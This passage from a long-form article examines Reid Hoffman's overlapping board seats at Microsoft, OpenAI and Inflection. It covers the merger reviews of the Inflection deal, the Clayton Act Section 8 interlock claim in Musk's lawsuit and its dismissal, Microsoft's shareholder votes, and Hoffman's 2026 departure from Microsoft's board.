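Hoffman also sat on the board committee that oversees competition and antitrust matters. The CMA sent Microsoft questions about the Inflection deal on March 22, three days after the announcement. If the committee discussed the inquiry, Hoffman had an obvious reason to recuse himself, but Microsoft's disclosure covers only the meetings that approved the deal, so it doesn't show whether he did.

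Douglas Chia, a senior fellow at Rutgers Law School's corporate governance center, said that when a director discloses a conflict, the board normally lets him keep both seats as long as he leaves the room when the other company comes up. The remaining directors can then discuss the price, or whether to abandon the deal, without him listening, and the company keeps his advice on everything else.

David Berger, the Silicon Valley lawyer, offered a broader defense. He told Meyer that people in California often believe knowledge passing between companies creates value, and that this is why the state restricts agreements that stop employees from joining competitors. That argument works better for an engineer who changes jobs than for a director who sits on two boards and owes loyalty to both companies.

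Chia acknowledged the main objection, that a recused director still holds confidential information from both sides. He also warned that when a company buys a smaller rival connected to one of its directors, shareholders may sue, arguing that the board acted in its own interest.

Recusal kept Hoffman out of Microsoft's decision, where his money was most directly at stake, and there is no evidence that he broke it, but it could do little about what he already knew. He was also a director of Inflection, whose board had its own decision to make, and Microsoft's disclosure does not cover what he did there. If he advised Inflection on the price, he did so after years of hearing Microsoft's plans.

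Hoffman defended the deal on LinkedIn. He called the announcement a "good day for everyone involved in Inflection", Bloomberg reported, and wrote that "all of Inflection's investors will have a good outcome today". He also expected "good future upside". The reported payouts support his claim about investors, at least in that none of them lost money. Robison doubted the future upside because Inflection had lost key members of its team.

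These remarks were about Inflection's investors. For Microsoft's shareholders, who paid for those investors' good outcome, the best available argument is that Microsoft got an experienced team that could start work immediately, at a cost that was small for a company with $88 billion in annual profit.

### The merger reviews

Competition authorities examined whether the deal was a merger and whether it would reduce competition. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a formal investigation in July 2024 and cleared the deal on September 4. It decided that the deal was a merger because part of Inflection's business had come under Microsoft's control. Microsoft and Inflection together had 60% to 70% of UK visits to a group of 14 chatbots, if OpenAI's products were counted as Microsoft's. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, contributed less than five percentage points of that and ranked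 tenth. The CMA concluded that losing such a weak competitor would not substantially reduce competition.

Seven EU member states asked the European Commission to review the deal. On September 3 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail, that a country could not refer a merger it had no power to review itself. All seven withdrew their requests, and the European Commission (2024) announced on September 18 that it would take no decision. It still regarded the deal as a merger under EU law, according to XM's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says*. The Dutch authority, ACM, said that it had been concerned about Microsoft eliminating an innovative newcomer, but that the deal fell below the Dutch thresholds.

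Germany reached a similar result that November. The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) described the deal as a de facto takeover worth more than €400 million, which was large enough for a review. But German law also requires the target to have substantial operations in the country, and Pi had too few German users to qualify.

In the United States, the deal did not automatically trigger a review, because Microsoft had not formally bought Inflection's assets. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already looking into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. In June 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the FTC was also investigating whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to avoid scrutiny.

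None of the European authorities' published accounts examines Hoffman's two seats. The CMA mentions him once, as a founder and board member of Inflection, and does not say that he was also a Microsoft director. It removed a good deal of confidential material from the public version, so it may have considered the matter privately. But a merger review is about the effect on customers and rivals, and a director's loyalty is normally a question for shareholders and the courts.

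### Inflection and Microsoft AI after the deal

Inflection continued under a new chief executive, Sean White, who had led research and development at Mozilla. The company shifted its focus from consumers to businesses and planned to sell access to its models through Azure and other services. In August 2024 it announced a limit on how many messages free users could send to Pi, to save computing power for its business products. It also let users export their conversations. Hoffman was still on Inflection's board that October, when Microsoft issued its proxy statement.

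At Microsoft, Suleyman's division took over Copilot for consumers, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser.

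## The interlock lawsuit and the departure from Microsoft's board, 2024 to 2026

The published merger reviews of the Inflection deal did not challenge Hoffman's two board seats. In November 2024, Elon Musk's lawyers argued in a federal court in California that Hoffman's earlier overlap, on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI, had violated Section 8 of the Clayton Act. The court dismissed the claim four months later without deciding whether the overlap had broken the law.

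### What Section 8 prohibits

Section 8 applies when one person serves as a director or officer of two corporations at the same time. Both must do business in interstate commerce, and they must compete with each other, so that an agreement between them to stop competing would violate the antitrust laws. The section does not cover banks.

Each corporation must also be large enough. Under the thresholds in force when Musk sued, which change every year, each needed more than $48,559,000 in capital, surplus and undivided profits. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) lists three exemptions for companies that compete only in a small part of their business. An overlap is exempt if any of these is true:

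- Either company's competing sales are below $4,855,900.
- Either company's competing sales are below 2% of its own total sales.
- Each company's competing sales are below 4% of its own total sales.

A director also gets a year's grace if he was eligible when elected and a later change turned the overlap into an illegal one.

A plaintiff does not have to prove that the interlock harmed competition. In *TRW v. FTC* (1981), the federal appeals court for the western states said the law was meant to remove the "opportunity or temptation" to collude. None of the exemptions depends on recusal, so a director could leave the room for every sensitive discussion and still violate the law.

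To decide whether two companies compete, the *TRW* court looked mainly at whether customers could use one company's product in place of the other's. It also considered whether the industry saw the products as rivals, whether the companies made them in similar ways, and whether they had different customers.

### Hoffman's three pairs of seats

No published ruling applies these tests to Hoffman's seats, so any answer is an inference from the known facts.

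Hoffman clearly sat on both the Microsoft and OpenAI boards for five years, but it is much less clear that the companies competed during that time. Musk's lawyers compared ChatGPT with Microsoft's Copilot, but OpenAI released ChatGPT only about three months before Hoffman resigned from its board. For the earlier years, a court would have to decide whether Microsoft sold a substitute for the access to models that OpenAI sold. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology could have made the two companies competitors if customers could get much the same model from either.

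Even then, Microsoft's size might have made the overlap lawful. The overlap was exempt if Microsoft's sales of products that competed with OpenAI's were less than 2% of its revenue, however much OpenAI sold. Microsoft's revenue in fiscal 2025 was $281.7 billion, according to its *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025), so the threshold that year was about $5.6 billion. It was lower in earlier years but still in the billions.

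The grace period might also have protected Hoffman. If the two companies became competitors only when OpenAI released ChatGPT, he left OpenAI's board well within a year of becoming ineligible. But Microsoft's shareholders re-elected him annually, and a court might have had to decide whether he was still eligible at the latest election.

OpenAI's structure raises another difficulty, because Hoffman was a director of the charity that controlled the for-profit business. A court would have to decide whether the charity itself competed with Microsoft or whether its directors should count as directors of the business.

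Microsoft and Inflection are easier to describe as competitors, at least from May 2023, when Inflection launched Pi. The CMA put both companies' chatbots in the same group. But Pi was free, so Inflection's competing sales may never have reached $4.9 million while Suleyman ran the company. They could have reached it after March 2024, when Inflection began selling to businesses and Hoffman stayed on its board. Inflection's yearly revenue from products that competed with Microsoft's would probably decide the question.

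Hoffman's seats at OpenAI and Inflection overlapped for at most a year, and the overlap ended two months before Pi's launch. Inflection probably had no competing sales in that time, so Section 8 would not have applied, although these two companies were the most direct rivals of the three. Because the exemptions depend on sales, the law does little about a director who sits on the boards of an established company and a startup preparing to compete with it, even though the established company's plans are most useful to the startup at that stage.

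### Musk's claim

Musk filed his original complaint in August 2024 and first mentioned Section 8 in his amended complaint of November 14. The amended complaint also added Microsoft, Hoffman and Microsoft executive Deannah Templeton as defendants. Musk's company xAI joined as a plaintiff, as did Shivon Zilis, who had served on OpenAI's board with Hoffman.

Templeton was Microsoft's vice president of partnerships and operations in its technology and research division. From November 2023 to July 2024 she was a board observer at OpenAI, where she could attend meetings and receive information but not vote. Microsoft obtained the seat after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft. Nadella said in an interview four days after the dismissal that Microsoft would never again "get surprised like this", and the company had its seat eight days later.

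On November 29, Musk's law firm asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would apply until the case was decided. Toberoff & Associates' *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024) stated that Microsoft and OpenAI together held nearly 70% of the generative AI market, and that Microsoft itself called OpenAI a competitor. The firm wanted the court to forbid further interlocks and to stop both companies from using sensitive information that Hoffman or Templeton had obtained, or continuing any plans made through them.

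The lawyers acknowledged that no court seemed to have decided whether Section 8 covers directors who cannot vote. They argued that the law should cover them, because an observer hears the same secrets as a director and can report them to her employer. Their argument is a reasonable reading of the law's purpose, though the text mentions only directors and officers.

The case against Hoffman did not depend on such an extension, since he had been a full voting director of both organizations. It was weakest in its evidence that the two had competed before March 2023. The lawyers asserted that Microsoft and OpenAI had been competitors "at all relevant times" and that both had exceeded the sales threshold, but they gave no sales figures for either company in their motion. They said the defendants had to prove that an exemption applied.

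Toberoff & Associates also challenged Hoffman's account of how he handled conflicts. According to the motion, he said in one interview that he should not be in the room when two of his companies negotiated, and in another that he "sometimes" was. If that description is accurate, it weakens the assumption that he always recused himself. But it comes from his opponents, who quoted only a few words and did not identify the companies or meetings he was talking about, so it doesn't establish what he did when Microsoft invested in OpenAI.

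The request for an injunction did not rely on Hoffman's seat at Inflection, so the lawyers did not ask the court in that motion to rule on the overlap that lasted through the $650 million deal. They said he was still on Inflection's board, but that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff might complicate showing what harm the overlap had caused. They also set aside a theory that Greylock had used him as its representative on other companies' boards, because the law on partnerships was unsettled.

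### The defense and the agencies' reply

OpenAI's lawyers answered that the court had no live dispute to resolve, because neither Hoffman nor Templeton still had any role on OpenAI's board. Hoffman had left 20 months before the amended complaint, and Templeton four months before it.

The Justice Department and the FTC, which enforce Section 8, responded on January 10, 2025. They took no position on the facts, and so did not accuse Hoffman of breaking the law. They were concerned that a ruling for the defendants might let any company escape a Section 8 case by having the director resign.

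A case becomes moot when a ruling would no longer make a difference. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission argued that resignation alone does not make an interlock case moot, because the person could take up a similar seat once the case is over. The defendant must show that the violation is very unlikely to happen again. In *TRW*, the appeals court held that the case was not moot even though the director had resigned, decided not to stand for re-election and sworn to avoid such seats in future.

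The agencies added that an interlock can do harm after it ends. If a director has passed secrets from one company to another, the second can keep using them for as long as they remain sensitive. This argument best fit Hoffman's situation, since he stayed on Microsoft's board after leaving OpenAI's, but it still required evidence that he had passed on secrets.

The agencies also supported part of the case against Templeton. They wrote that an observer may count as a director in some circumstances, for example when a company sends one to get around the ban. In a memo to clients, the law firm Cadwalader described this as the position of the Justice Department and a unanimous FTC. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson, joined by fellow FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak, supported the filing but objected to a separate argument based on the FTC's own statute.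 Neither objected to what the agencies had written about Section 8.

Bloomberg's November 2025 commentary *Clayton Act Scrutiny's Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* treated the agencies' filing as a sign that they intended to enforce Section 8 more widely.

### The ruling of March 4, 2025

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California had voiced "significant concerns" at a hearing in early February, but she decided the interlock claim on standing. Standing requires a plaintiff to show an actual or threatened injury of his own before a court will rule on his claim. The plaintiffs and the agencies had relied on cases about mootness, but she held that those cases did not help someone who lacked standing when he sued.

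The difference depends on when the interlock ended and who has to prove what.

| Case | When the director left | Who brought the case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W.T. Grant* (1953) | After the complaint | US government | Not moot |
| *TRW* (1981) | Before the complaint | FTC | Not moot |
| Musk's claim (2025) | 20 months before it for Hoffman, four for Templeton | Musk and xAI | No standing |

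In *W.T. Grant*, the Supreme Court's interlock case, the director resigned just after the government sued. The Court held that his resignation did not make the case moot, because a defendant could otherwise resign, have the case thrown out and then "return to his old ways". But it upheld the lower court's dismissal of the case without an injunction. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the rule on mootness but said that it applies only to a case that was valid when it began, which requires that the conduct had not already stopped and ceased to threaten the plaintiff.

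She took this distinction from *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment*, a 1998 Supreme Court decision. The government had argued that courts should presume a future injury when a defendant stops breaking the law before anyone sues. The Court refused, writing that this "makes a sword out of a shield". A plaintiff can use the presumption to stop a defendant from escaping a lawsuit, but he needs an injury of his own to start one. *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* later confirmed that the burden of proof also differs. A defendant who claims that a case is moot must show that the conduct will not recur, while a plaintiff who wants standing must show that it probably will.

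*TRW* was harder to set aside because it came from the appeals court directly above Gonzalez Rogers's, and the director in that case had also resigned before the complaint. She concluded that she could not use it to give Musk standing without contradicting later Supreme Court decisions.

The remaining question was whether Hoffman or Templeton might return to OpenAI's board. The plaintiffs submitted articles and interviews suggesting that Hoffman had been unhappy to leave, but the judge found that these did not show a real threat of another interlock. The plaintiffs also argued that antitrust regulators had pressured the two to resign, but she found no concrete evidence of such pressure. She denied the injunction and dismissed the Section 8 claim.

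The judge did not decide whether Microsoft and OpenAI had competed, whether either company's sales were too small for the law to apply, or whether an observer counts as a director. Her ruling therefore leaves open whether Hoffman's two seats were lawful, although Musk's lawyers had called the violation "blatant".

The judge's reasoning is strongest on the risk of another interlock, but she did not separately discuss the agencies' other argument, about secrets that a company still has after the director leaves. The plaintiffs would have struggled with that argument anyway, because they needed to identify information that Hoffman had passed on and that was still hurting them in November 2024. Musk had founded xAI only in March 2023, the month Hoffman left OpenAI's board, so xAI could hardly have lost business to the interlock while it lasted.

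Government enforcers brought both *W.T. Grant* and *TRW*. They act for the public and do not have to show that a competitor lost money. The 2025 ruling does not settle whether the FTC could have brought a case over Hoffman's seats after he resigned.

#### The rest of the lawsuit

Musk's amended complaint contained 26 claims. The judge expected that the full case would not be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028, but she offered an early trial on his claim that OpenAI was betraying its charitable purpose, and possibly on related contract claims. She said she would put all ancillary claims on hold. Any remaining claims against Hoffman would presumably have been among them. It is unclear what became of those claims.

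The early trial ended in May 2026 with a verdict for OpenAI, which did not revive the interlock claim.

### How shareholders voted

Microsoft's shareholders could object to Hoffman's conflicts each December by voting against his re-election. He received 99.20% of the vote at the 2024 meeting, a few weeks after Musk's lawyers named him as a defendant and Microsoft disclosed his ties to the Inflection deal. Microsoft's *Submission of Matters to a Vote of Security Holders* records about 5.15 billion shares for him and 42 million against.

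His support barely changed the following year, when he received 99.07%, the fifth-highest share among 12 candidates, according to Microsoft's results (2025). John David Rainey, the chief financial officer of Walmart and a new nominee, came first with 99.72%. Nadella received 93.46%, and Hugh Johnston, who chaired the Audit Committee, came last with 91.53%.

The votes against Johnston and Nadella show that some large shareholders were willing to oppose individual directors, but very few of them opposed Hoffman. The results are not a judgment on whether his seats were legal. He ran unopposed, and the 2024 proxy statement had left out the price of the Inflection deal and the hiring of Inflection's staff.

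### Leaving Microsoft's board

Hoffman told Microsoft on June 2, 2026, that he would not stand for re-election at that year's annual meeting, and Microsoft announced the decision three days later. Microsoft said in its *Form 8-K* (2026) that he would serve until the meeting and that his decision was not due to any disagreement with management over the company's "operations, policies, or practices".

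Hoffman's stated reason for leaving was Manas AI, a drug-discovery company he had co-founded. Bloomberg's *LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman to Leave Microsoft's Board* (2026) reports that, in a video of a conversation with Nadella, he said the company was making so much progress that he needed "to get back to founder mode". Nothing published contradicts this explanation. Neither the explanation nor Microsoft's filing mentions his other AI interests.

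Hoffman has also reportedly invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with each other. Section 8 does not cover those investments because it applies to directors and officers, not shareholders. But while he was on Microsoft's board, the investments could give him a personal interest in its dealings with either company. His departure removes that potential conflict at Microsoft and any remaining overlap with Inflection's board.

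On October 21, Microsoft nominated John Collison, the co-founder and president of the payments company Stripe, to its board. Johnston is also leaving, so the board would shrink from 13 members to 12. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft nominates Stripe's Collison to its board and trims Nadella's pay* that Stripe helps run the checkout feature in Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft classed Collison as independent, but its proxy statement did not mention any business between the two companies, according to GeekWire. The omission resembles Microsoft's earlier silence about Hoffman's ties to OpenAI and Inflection, although Stripe is a supplier, not an AI competitor.

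Microsoft's shareholders have not yet voted. The company's *Annual Meeting* page gives the date as December 8, 2026, so Hoffman is still a director as of December 5.
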